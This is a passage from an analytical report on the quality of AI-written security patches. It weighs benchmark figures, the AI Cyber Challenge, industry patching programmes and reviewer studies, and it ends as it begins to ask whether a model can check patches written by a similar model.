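Trail of Bits excluded attempts that seemed to use the official fix and counted 2,634 of the remaining 3,067 patches (86%) as blocking the exploit supplied with the task. 1Password graded about twice as many patches, so the two rates describe different sets.

They also measure different things, since a patch can block one exploit without closing the flaw. The 2,634 patches that stopped the known exploit should include all the clean fixes, because a patch that fails to stop it has not closed the vulnerability. But they also include shallow guards, patches that reject valid inputs, and patches with new flaws. The share of clean fixes is therefore below 86% by an unknown amount, and Wheeler writes that Trail of Bits itself calls the figure far too generous as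 a measure of repair.

PatchBench gives some idea of how large that number can be. In its tests, only 61% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original attack passed every check. That proportion may not hold for 1Password's six flaws, which are of different kinds and include several that do not involve memory errors.

The 86% is an upper limit only for the patches that Trail of Bits counted. The same models might have blocked the exploit more often with accurate prompts and permission to run tests.

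### 1Password's reply and revision

1Password published a revised version of the August paper on 26 October 2026. The August title said that "frontier models'" patches are often flawed. The new title, according to Yamashita, limits the claim to patches for "complex, novel vulnerabilities". A note on the company's website says that Hoodlet is an author of the August paper but not of the October changes.

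1Password responds that the study was meant to reflect conditions developers plausibly work under, including default settings, cost limits, and information that may be wrong. It accepts that these conditions may have held the agents back and names stronger verification as the next thing to study. It has released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, so that others can test them without relying on the models' grades.

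The revision also changed the stated hypothesis. In August, the researchers wrote that they had expected the models to fail, or to add new vulnerabilities, at a rate above 30%. In the October post, they gave an expected success rate above 67%. The two thresholds are nearly equivalent, one stated as failure and the other as success, but they make the result look different. The 53.9% failure rate confirms the August prediction, while the 26.0% success rate contradicts the October one.

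1Password's post also includes comments from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic said that AI now produces patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running them instead of reading them, with human experts making the final decision for now.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest in its outcome. 1Password sells security software and used the paper to introduce its research group. The August paper also criticised two patches from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in that programme (PentesterLab, 2026), built Buttercup, one of the automated patching systems that Shen and colleagues tested. According to Hussain, the three people who wrote the 1Password paper all worked at Trail of Bits immediately before joining 1Password. Hussain also used to work there and is a 1Password customer. Ottenheimer mixes his technical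 points with unrelated accusations against 1Password and says he is filing a complaint about the study. PatchBench comes from a university, but its funding includes gifts from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score.

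## What has happened when AI systems find and fix flaws in real software?

Most of the tests described so far gave an agent a flaw that somebody else had found. A system that finds the flaw itself might write a better patch, because finding it can involve working out how the code fails. But a fuzzer can find a crash without identifying the cause, so a model that relies on one may have little more to work from than the crash report. The largest public test of finding and fixing flaws together is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded with a six-day final in August 2025.

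### The AI Cyber Challenge

Seven teams reached the final. Their systems had to work without human help for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of access to language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the competition's database and the teams' code. Many of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta, the winner, though the organisers and some rival teams also contributed.

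The scored tasks used 24 open-source projects in C and Java, including curl and Wireshark, with 63 known vulnerabilities. The organisers had written most of these for the contest, so that the fixes could not have been in any model's training data. Some tasks required the systems to search a whole project, and others to check recent changes. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

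A PoC earned one or two points and a patch three to six. Immediate submissions got full marks and last-minute ones got half. In the semifinal, a team had needed its own PoC to get credit for a patch. The organisers dropped that rule because it penalised systems that were good at patching flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, they ran each patch against every team's PoCs.

According to the organisers' figures in CyberScoop, the teams together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched.

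These totals probably understate what the systems could do, because several broke down. Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which may be why two of the leading systems performed worse partway through. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Zhang and colleagues list nine flaws that the competition systems did not patch but that ordinary coding agents could patch in the laboratory.

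The accuracy figures are more useful for comparing the two skills, because they cover only what each team submitted. The table leaves out duplicates.

| Team | PoCs judged | PoCs correct | Patches judged | Patches correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 100% | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 31 | 90.3% | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 55 | 61.8% | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 35 | 80.0% | 60 | 23.3% |
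| Shellphish | 31 | 90.3% | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 | 91.1% | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 100% | 3 | 33.3% |

Six of the seven teams were more accurate with proofs of concept (PoCs) than with patches, partly because a PoC is easier to check. The very low patch scores of Theori and Fuzzing Brain came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Shellphish was the exception among the seven. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, and it submitted few patches.

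Some systems fixed flaws they had never managed to trigger. Shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, had five similar overflows in one long function that reads JSON data. Three systems patched some of these without a proof of concept (PoC), and Zhang and colleagues explain that some systems recognised the repeated mistake and corrected every instance at once.

Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched, and four of those were infinite loops. A program that hangs leaves much less evidence of the cause than one that crashes, so a proof of concept for an infinite loop gives a patching agent little idea of where to look.

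### The 16% and the 38%

Shen and colleagues, who tested the top three competition systems on PatchBench, cite this analysis when they report that between 16% and 38% of the patches by Team Atlanta and Claude Code were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. The two figures come from different experiments.

The 16% figure comes from the final, where the organisers rejected six of Team Atlanta's 37 judged patches. Zhang and colleagues treat the six as plausible but wrong. Some of them may have failed an automatic check, though, because their accuracy table does not separate such patches from those that only a person caught.

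Team Atlanta's own report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), gives a less favourable count. The team's system submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws, and the organisers credited 31 after inspecting the patches by hand. The other 11 (26%) received no credit. Some may have been duplicates, but the organisers did not tell the team which patches had failed.

The 38% comes from a laboratory test in which Claude Code was given known flaws to fix. Zhang and colleagues ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and gave it the PoC and the sanitizer's report for each of the 63 flaws. For 53 of them, it produced a patch that compiled, stopped the PoC and passed the functional tests. Two experts read those patches and judged 20 of them wrong. MultiRetrieval, a simple agent taken from Team Atlanta's system, did slightly worse, with 26 of 57 such patches judged wrong.

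The developers of Mongoose, a web server, merge many source files into one large file before compiling. Markers in the merged file made the sanitizer report the original file names, so the agents patched those files and missed the merged one. In Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, an agent had to stop malicious links from pointing outside the target folder. It rewrote relative links as absolute ones, when it should have checked the links without changing them.

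The system that had found the flaws it patched had the lower error rate, 16% against 38%. The finding alone can't be credited for this, since Team Atlanta also ran eight patching agents and used a model to judge the results. But it probably did help, because before submitting a patch, the system tested it against all the PoCs it had collected. Zhang and colleagues report that the more accurate systems tended to use several PoCs, fuzz the patched program, or have a model review its failed attempts.

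Team Atlanta repeated the laboratory test in February 2026 with ten combinations of agent and newer model. The best combination repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. The improvement may be larger than this suggests, because the earlier agent had three runs at each flaw and the newer ones had one, with up to three attempts per run.

The researchers read all 630 patches and found 145 that had passed the automatic checks but were wrong. They sorted these by type of fault, placing some in more than one category. The most common fault, in 55 cases, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. In 38 cases the patch treated the symptom rather than the cause, and in 28 it added a guard in the right place that was too weak. For a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols,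 when the correct fix was to switch it off.

### Glasswing, Daybreak and CodeMender

Contest organisers can pay people to judge every patch, but outside a contest that work falls to the companies that run the AI systems and to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The table gives the latest public figures for four efforts.

| Programme | Flaws reported | Patches written | Fixes released or merged | Human review |
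|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source scan (November 2026) | 5,087 | No total | 629 | Outside firms check many of the reports; maintainers handle the fixes |
| Patch the Planet (November 2026) | 2,055 | 679 | 472 | Trail of Bits checks every report; maintainers decide on patches |
| Daybreak's own research (June 2026) | No total | No total | No total | OpenAI and partner researchers confirm findings |
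| CodeMender (October 2025) | No total | No total | 72, according to press reports | Researchers read every patch |

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let about 50 partner organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix. It does not count the patches that Claude wrote, so its total of 629 fixes does not measure how well the model repairs code.

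OpenAI runs a cybersecurity effort called Daybreak. In June 2026, the company described 34 confirmed vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system, more than ten exploitable ones in Safari and five in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For the Linux kernel, it reported hundreds of possible issues and 24 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater privileges. It withheld technical details where disclosure was still under way and did not give the total number of patches.

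Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak that helps open-source projects, publishes the most complete record of fixes. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that in the first week, Trail of Bits' engineers and OpenAI's models found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects. By November, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* listed 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. Two-thirds of the issues still had no patch. Maintainers had merged 472 of the 679 patches, and the other 207 were open.

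Those two numbers add up to exactly 679, so either maintainers had not rejected any patches or Trail of Bits leaves rejected patches out of the count. The figures also combine the work of engineers and models. One maintainer reported that the patches needed only minor tweaks, but Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced its patching agent, CodeMender, software projects had already accepted many of its patches. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. In *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, Google credits CodeMender and Big Sleep, an agent that finds flaws, with "incredible success" in protecting its own systems, including Chrome. The number of accepted patches is hard to interpret without knowing how many the reviewers discarded first.

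### Why fixes lag behind findings

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) argued that progress in software security used to be limited by how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, but was now limited by how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch the ones AI models found.

Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Outside firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

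For each finding, someone must reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainers must then design and release a patch. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, though such averages normally leave out bugs that are still open. For comparison, Shen and colleagues cite a Project Zero figure of 52 days for software vendors in 2021.

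Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, some fixes had probably gone uncounted because no advisory accompanied them, and maintainers were overloaded. Anthropic also said that customers had used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those companies were fixing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers. This supports the view that coordination takes much of the time, but Anthropic did not report how many of the patches were correct.

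As of May, 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or 6%, had been patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November, the share had risen to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had also grown, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

### Doubts about the Glasswing figures

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) questioned the May report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

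A low patch count alone is weak evidence of a problem with the data. Maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so the number of patches should be compared with the number of flaws reported, not with the 23,019 candidates. Anthropic also has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret. Schneier's complaint about trust is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot check a total made up of secret findings.

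Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, and releases the description once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check that the description matches the hash. This stops Anthropic from rewriting a finding afterwards, but does not show that an undisclosed finding is real.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger listed 202, a difference Garrity could not reconcile. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Eighteen findings had already been fixed when Anthropic reported them.

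Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real, noting that the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. That count is weak evidence against the claim because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a withdrawal can simply mean that someone edited the description, which produces a new hash and a new entry. But the same page shows that the claim means less than it seems to, because Anthropic counts as real both duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, but not the number of patched flaws, after discovering that many reported findings duplicated others.

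OpenAI says its models produce many false alarms, which is why Trail of Bits engineers check every finding first. In NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, Justin Cappos, who helped design the AI Cyber Challenge's format, said AI tools had done better than expected but called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk".

### How often do ordinary patches fail?

A 20% error rate for AI patches would be less worrying if human patches failed as often. In Stone's review, six of 24 exploited vulnerabilities were closely related to known ones, which suggests that incomplete fixes are a problem. But the review covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't show how often human patches fail overall.

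*Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a search by Oren Yomtov of Terra Security for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or open to bypass. He searched all published CVE records, the standard public entries for vulnerabilities, and all advisories that GitHub had reviewed. The share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported as broken had been low and steady for years, but it rose about eightfold in 2026. Vendors' fixes for flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities turned out to be broken about four times as often as their other fixes.

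Roundcube is a webmail program. In March 2026 its developers added a check to stop it from following links to private network addresses. The check missed other ways of writing those addresses, as well as domain names that lead to them. The developers needed three more rounds of fixes, the last in August.

The missing human error rate can't be calculated from Yomtov's data. Markovic gives the increases but not the underlying percentages. A faulty fix is also counted only if somebody finds the fault and publishes it, and Yomtov suspects that patches for exploited flaws look worse because more people study them. The jump in 2026 could come from worse patches, or from more people and AI tools looking for faults in them. Some of the 2026 patches may be AI-written, so the earlier years are a better guide to human work.

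### Copy Fail and freenginx

flyingpenguin's attack on the 1Password study gives a much harsher human baseline, "zero for two", because it counts the maintainers' first fixes for the Linux kernel and the web server freenginx as defective.

Taeyang Lee of Theori, the company behind one of the competition systems, reported the Linux flaw, Copy Fail. The kernel developer Herbert Xu wrote the main fix, which appears in a message to an Ubuntu mailing list, Pellizzer (2026), *crypto: algif_aead - Revert to operating out-of-place*. An earlier change had made part of the kernel's encryption code write its output over its input. Xu mostly undid that change, so the code again uses separate memory for input and output.

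According to flyingpenguin, this fix needed a correction for an off-by-one error. Public records show that the repair involved more than Xu's change. openEuler, a Linux distribution, lists it among eleven related changes, including one titled "Fix page reassignment overflow in af_alg_pull_tsgl", which is probably the correction flyingpenguin means. Another of the eleven came from Lee, who had reported the flaw. AlmaLinux, another distribution, combined ten changes in its Copy Fail patch.

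A list of related changes does not show that the first one caused the problems the others repair. Kernel developers usually record a bug's origin in a "Fixes" line. For one of the companion changes, *crypto: algif_aead - Fix minimum RX size check for decryption* (2026), that line names an older overhaul of the code's memory management, not Xu's repair. The openEuler list does not give the origin of the page reassignment overflow. Xu's patch may have introduced it or left an older bug in place. The patch needed further changes either way, but it added a flaw only if it introduced the overflow.

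The freenginx claim has less support. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own, and the replacement let a remote user crash the server. freenginx was among the first participants in Patch the Planet, so the setting is plausible. But flyingpenguin names two commits for Copy Fail and none for freenginx, so the freenginx claim rests on its reading of 1Password's August paper. Even if both claims are true, two fixes that came up in a dispute over something else don't show how often human fixes fail.

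### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing programmers with AI systems fairly would require both to repair the same flaws, with the same information, tools and time. The flaws would have to be new, so that neither could use a published fix. The AI Cyber Challenge came close to providing the material, with dozens of newly written flaws and tests for each. Giving those flaws to professional programmers under the same conditions would have produced a human baseline.

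The judges should also compare first drafts with first drafts and reviewed patches with reviewed patches, because a maintainer's released fix has often been through review, while most benchmarks score an agent's unreviewed work. They should not know who wrote each patch, and should look equally hard for ways around all of them, since a patch can seem sound simply because nobody has tried to bypass it. The companies with programmes already running would need to publish the patches that their own reviewers discarded and those that maintainers refused.

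The competition results can't show whether finding a flaw helps a system fix it, because the systems that found flaws also had more agents, test inputs and computing power than the single-agent systems in the laboratory. To test this, researchers would need to have the same model patch some flaws it had found and others that came from elsewhere, with an equally good PoC and report for each.

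## Do developers accept faulty patches?

In most projects a person still decides whether to accept a patch, so a faulty one usually does harm only if a reviewer approves it. Reviewers may approve too many faulty patches because they come from a capable machine. Researchers call this automation bias, a tendency to trust automated output more than it deserves. Drawing on older research, *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bias tends to grow as a tool improves, because its occasional failures become harder to notice.

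Whether developers accept faulty patches involves three separate questions: whether they notice that a patch is wrong, whether they trust it more or less because an AI wrote it, and what they merge in practice. A reviewer who distrusts AI may still miss a faulty patch, and a project may merge a good patch that nobody has read closely.

### Telling wrong patches from right ones

In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) tested whether 72 master's students in computer science would notice faulty patches. The researchers collected 34 patches that seven automatic repair tools had generated for seven real vulnerabilities in Java projects. These tools were research programs, not today's coding assistants. All 34 patches had passed the available tests, so the students could judge them only by reading the code.

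Experts had sorted the patches by hand into correct, partly correct and wrong. A partly correct patch removes the vulnerability but may break something else. For each flaw, the students saw the faulty line and four or five patches, and judged each patch themselves.

| Experts' verdict | Students said wrong | Students said partly correct | Students said correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
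| Partly correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

These percentages come from the individual verdicts tabulated in the paper. The paper's text gives a lower figure, 43%, for the share of wrong patches that students called wrong, and does not explain the difference.

Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones, and that code review is an effective filter. The table supports the first conclusion, but mainly because the students called most patches wrong. They rejected 67% of the wrong patches and 56% of the correct ones, a difference of only 11 points. The students rarely approved a wrong patch, but they were not good at distinguishing wrong patches from correct ones.

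Three correct patches for an infinite loop in Apache Commons Compress worked by deleting useless code. Some students saw that the code served no purpose, but others rejected the patches because they thought removing code was a bad idea. That suspicion is often reasonable, since an agent can also stop a crash by deleting a feature that users need, as Buttercup did in nDPI. A reviewer has to know what the deleted code was for to tell the two cases apart.

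The students also had to adopt one patch for each flaw, even if they disliked all of them. Three of the seven flaws had no correct patch. For the other four, the students chose a correct patch 51% of the time, a partly correct one 18% of the time and a wrong one 31% of the time. Choosing at random would have produced a correct patch about 36% of the time. For an infinite loop in Apache Commons Imaging, four of the five patches were partly correct and one was wrong, and the students chose the wrong one 62% of the time.

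The forced choice makes these adoption figures a poor estimate of adoption in real review, where a maintainer can reject every patch. The students were also inexperienced. Before the course, 58% had never looked for vulnerabilities, and the course gave them an hour and a half of training. But a wrong patch from a current model may be harder to spot than one from these older tools, because it tends to come with sensible names, comments and a confident explanation.

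Reviewers' instructions also seem to affect whether they find vulnerabilities. Papotti and colleagues describe an online experiment by Braz and colleagues (2022) with 150 developers, in which explicitly asking developers to review for security made them more likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further.

### The "security tool" label

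In the second half of their experiment, Papotti and colleagues told the students that some of the patches came from a tool built for security, and let them change their choices. They truthfully told one group that SeqTrans specialises in vulnerabilities, and falsely told the other group the same about a general repair tool.

In both groups, more students then adopted the patches that carried the security label (p < 0.00001). Following the true label may have been no safer than following a false one, because SeqTrans's patches were wrong for six of the seven flaws. In the group given the true label, 36 switches were from one wrong patch to another, and 17 were from a correct patch to a wrong one.

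The researchers attribute this to authority bias, a readiness to defer to an apparent expert. They rejected the possibility that the students had simply reconsidered, because so many of the switches brought no improvement or made things worse. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, since people can also reconsider and get it wrong. A third group, given a second chance but no label, would have shown how many students switch without one.

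The label also doesn't fully explain why participants chose SeqTrans's patches. Before they knew what SeqTrans was, they chose its patches 36% of the time, more often than any other tool's, and about three-quarters of the SeqTrans patches they chose were wrong. Papotti and colleagues speculate that the patches contained patterns that looked like security fixes. If so, developers can be more likely to choose a patch because it resembles a fix, even when it has no label.

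### Patches labelled as AI

A label can also lead reviewers to judge a patch less favorably. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 master's students at three European universities and 14 professionals from three companies. After they removed people who had refused consent or failed most of the attention checks, 79 students and all 14 professionals remained.

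Each participant reviewed four real vulnerabilities in Java programs: a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside its folder, two infinite loops, and an XML reader that could expose private files. For each, they saw two patches side by side, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They knew only that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests. They rated the patches, chose one and explained why.

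The researchers then falsely told participants that a person had written one of the patches and an AI the other. In half the rounds, the patch the participant had chosen got the human label, and in the other half, the AI label. Participants could then change their choice.

| | Switched when their choice was labelled human | Switched when their choice was labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6%) | 30 of 158 (19%) |
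| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Everyone | 12 of 186 (6%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

The odds of switching were about three times as high with the AI label, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Even with the label, participants kept their original choice 83% of the time. The professionals showed no bias, but they switched only four times in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a bias.

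When participants explained their final decision, 73% of the answers did not mention who had written the patch. That includes the answers for 25 of the 44 switches. Some of these participants may just have looked at the code again, but second thoughts alone should be about equally common under both labels, so they do not explain the gap between 6% and 17%. The AI label may have prompted a closer look, or participants may have reacted to it without saying so. In 21 other answers, participants expressed more trust in people, sometimes without giving a technical reason.

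All eight patches were correct. Iannone and colleagues tested them, reviewed them by hand, and kept only those that fixed the flaw without changing the program's other behaviour. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people accept faulty patches. It shows which of two good patches people prefer, and that some people will drop a good patch because of a label. If one of the two patches were faulty, the same reaction would help when the faulty patch was the AI's and do harm when it wasn't.

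The results of the two label experiments are compatible, because in both cases people favoured the source that sounded more expert. The word "security" attracted them to a tool when the alternatives were general tools. The word "AI" put them off when the alternative was a person. An assistant that its maker advertises as a security expert would carry both labels, and neither experiment tested that combination.

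It is also unclear which developers are most likely to distrust automatic fixes. Iannone and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Ryan and colleagues, done before language models wrote patches, found that novices were more willing to adopt automatic fixes and that experts preferred human ones. In the newer experiment, the students showed the bias against AI but the professionals did not.

### What makes a patch persuasive

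Before the labels appeared, participants explained why they chose a patch. Security came up in 45% of the answers, ease of understanding in 36%, handling of errors and existing behaviour in 31%, and ease of maintenance in 20%. An answer could include more than one reason.

Iannone and colleagues also used ratings on a five-point scale to predict which patches participants chose. Each extra point for preserving the program's functions multiplied the odds that a participant would choose the patch by 2.6. The factor was 2.5 for understanding how the fix worked, 2.1 for believing that it removed the vulnerability, and 1.9 for believing that it was ready to apply. Understanding a fix therefore mattered about as much as believing that it worked. In a closing questionnaire, 86% of participants said that readability had influenced them, and 82% said that code comments had.

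This could be a weakness, because a language model can explain a wrong fix as fluently as a right one. But in the few answers that described a conflict, participants tended to put security first. One wrote that the second patch was easier to understand but "misses one crucial step", and chose the other. The eight patches in the study were sound, so it does not show whether participants would also reject a well-explained patch whose missing step was harder to see.

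The professionals mentioned security in only 27% of their answers, compared with 49% for the students, and good coding practices in 14%, compared with 3% for the students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took correctness for granted because they knew that both patches had passed their tests. That assumption was right in this experiment, but it would be risky with real AI patches because, as Le and colleagues found, a patch can pass a project's old tests without fixing the bug. The suggestion rests on 56 answers from 14 people, so it needs further study before it can be treated as a finding about professionals.

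### Confidence when an AI writes the code

The idea that AI makes developers overconfident comes in large part from an experiment by Perry and colleagues (2022). According to Bappy and colleagues' summary, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Both the assistants and the way people use them have changed a great deal since then, and the participants were writing new code, not judging a patch.

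A later experiment by Serafini and colleagues is closer to review, because participants had to decide whether to use code that an AI had suggested. The researchers altered ChatGPT's responses to include insecure suggestions, such as scrambling passwords with MD5. According to Bappy and colleagues, developers often trusted these suggestions and did not check them properly. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. This is some of the most direct evidence that people accept bad code from an AI, though it too concerns new code rather than repairs.

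Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them do security-related coding tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None put a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. The researchers conclude that developers used to think about security while writing code but now do so mainly while reviewing the AI's code, when they are often short of time.

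Participants also trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. How long they had worked without AI tools did not reliably predict how well they did. Some had devised their own precautions, such as limiting an agent's permissions. Others asked the AI, once the code worked, whether any security concerns remained, which relies on the model to judge its own work.

The study had fifteen participants in sessions of about an hour, so it can show how such lapses happen but not how common they are. It also had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot show that the AI caused them. It is relevant to patches mainly because it suggests that an engineer may know what an incomplete fix looks like and still not check for one.

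### What maintainers merge

On GitHub, developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge, close or leave open. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started with 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in projects with more than 100 stars. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 675 that concerned security. All date from August 2025 or earlier.

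Maintainers had merged 354 of the 675 pull requests (52%), closed 219 without merging (32%) and left 102 open (15%). The researchers ran Semgrep, a security scanner, on each project before and after the change, and counted only new alerts.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merged ones with a new alert | Closed ones with a new alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 142 | 85% | 12% | 0% |
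| Claude Code | 33 | 67% | 23% | 11% |
| Cursor | 54 | 50% | 11% | 20% |
| Devin | 164 | 45% | 20% | 13% |
| GitHub Copilot | 282 | 39% | 12% | 15% |
| All | 675 | 52% | 14% | 13% |

Changes with a new alert were about as common among the merged pull requests as among the closed ones. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that reviewers often miss security weaknesses. But Sajadi and colleagues found that many scanner alerts are false alarms, so maintainers who merged a change despite an alert may have missed a weakness or correctly judged that there was none. The researchers also did not test whether the pull requests fixed the flaws they were meant to fix, so the 52% does not measure how often developers accept faulty patches.

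The reasons for rejection are weak evidence of how carefully maintainers read the code. Of the 219 closed pull requests, 39% had no explanation and 12% had been inactive for too long. Maintainers objected to bugs or broken interfaces in 11%, poor design in 6%, and failing or missing tests in 4%. The list of reasons has no separate entry for patches that leave the vulnerability open. Maintainers explicitly cited distrust of AI-written code in 2%, or about four cases. The bias that Iannone and colleagues measured may be rarer among maintainers, or some may have closed pull requests because of it without saying so.

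Half of the pull requests with informative commit messages (the short notes that describe a change) closed within 0.9 days, compared with 1.5 days for those with poorer messages. The averages were more than four days because some took much longer. These times cover the whole wait for a decision, so they don't show how long maintainers spent reviewing the code.

Acceptance depended heavily on the project and the person behind the request. Projects that merged most pull requests also merged most of these, and people with a good record of merged changes were more likely to get theirs merged. Pull requests that included test code had about half the odds of being merged as those without it. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the AI's tests were unconvincing. If maintainers are instead put off by tests in general, they are losing one of the few ways to check a fix.

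The 24 factors in the analysis do not include whether the same person opened and merged the pull request. This could matter more than any of them, because earlier work cited in the paper found that acceptance depends strongly on it. A developer who asks Codex for a fix and merges it personally has accepted a patch that no second person has reviewed. It is therefore unclear how many of the 354 merged changes had an independent reviewer.

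Good commit messages did not seem to help pull requests get merged. Of the poorer messages, 58% belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 46% of the informative ones. Much of that gap arises because Codex wrote mostly poor messages and had by far the highest merge rate. For Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, message quality made almost no difference. Participants in the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, however, said that clear code and comments had influenced them. Perhaps maintainers care less about explanations than people in experiments say they do, though commit messages also differ from code comments.

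### Is over-acceptance the right description?

The evidence supports the narrower claim that people are unreliable judges of security patches. In the only one of these experiments that used security patches known to be wrong, reviewers rejected too many patches, including most of the correct ones. They erred towards acceptance mainly when they had to choose something or when a label suggested expertise. Students became slightly more reluctant to accept when the label was "AI".

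Other results also suggest that developers don't accept every patch. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark. Papotti and colleagues mention a Facebook trial of Getafix, an older repair tool, in which developers accepted about 42% of 250 suggested fixes unchanged. Both results concern ordinary software changes, though. A reviewer can often see that a change is clumsy or breaks a convention, but the changed lines may not show that an attacker can still reach a flaw.

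The evidence that developers accept faulty code too readily comes mostly from studies of people who use an AI to write code, such as the experiments by Perry and Serafini. These developers want to finish the task and aren't checking a colleague's work for mistakes. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a vulnerability and reads the result before moving on may be more like them than like a formal code reviewer. If so, the risk is greater when developers check a patch they have just requested than when maintainers examine a stranger's patch.

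No experiment here has tested whether developers accept faulty patches from current models. Iannone and colleagues used patches from models that are now well over a year old, and Papotti and colleagues used patches from even older tools. Only 14 of the participants in these two experiments were professionals. The reviewers had no other work waiting, could not explore the whole project, and did not expect to be responsible for the result. A maintainer with dozens of reports waiting might be less careful than they were, or more careful because users depend on the code.

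Iannone and colleagues outline part of the missing experiment. Some participants would receive incorrect patches that pass the tests, which they could edit or discard and start again. A comparison group would repair the same flaws without suggestions. The researchers could then see whether mistakes in the suggested patches carry over into the final ones, and whether reviewers who start from an AI's patch do better or worse than programmers who start from nothing.

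## Can a model check a patch written by the same kind of model?

A project with more AI-written patches than its people can read can have a model review them too, as OpenAI does with its own code changes. How much this helps depends on how capable the reviewing model is and what it has in common with the model that wrote the patch.

An agent that reviews its own patch in the conversation where it wrote it can still see its notes, including any wrong theory about the cause of the flaw. Reviewing the patch in a new conversation removes the notes, but the same model may read the code and form the same wrong theory again. A project could also use a different model from the same family, such as Claude Sonnet to review a patch by Claude Opus, but the developer probably trained both on much of the same data. A model from another developer should have less in common with the one that wrote the patch,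 although the large developers all train on a great deal of the same public code.

### Why shared mistakes matter

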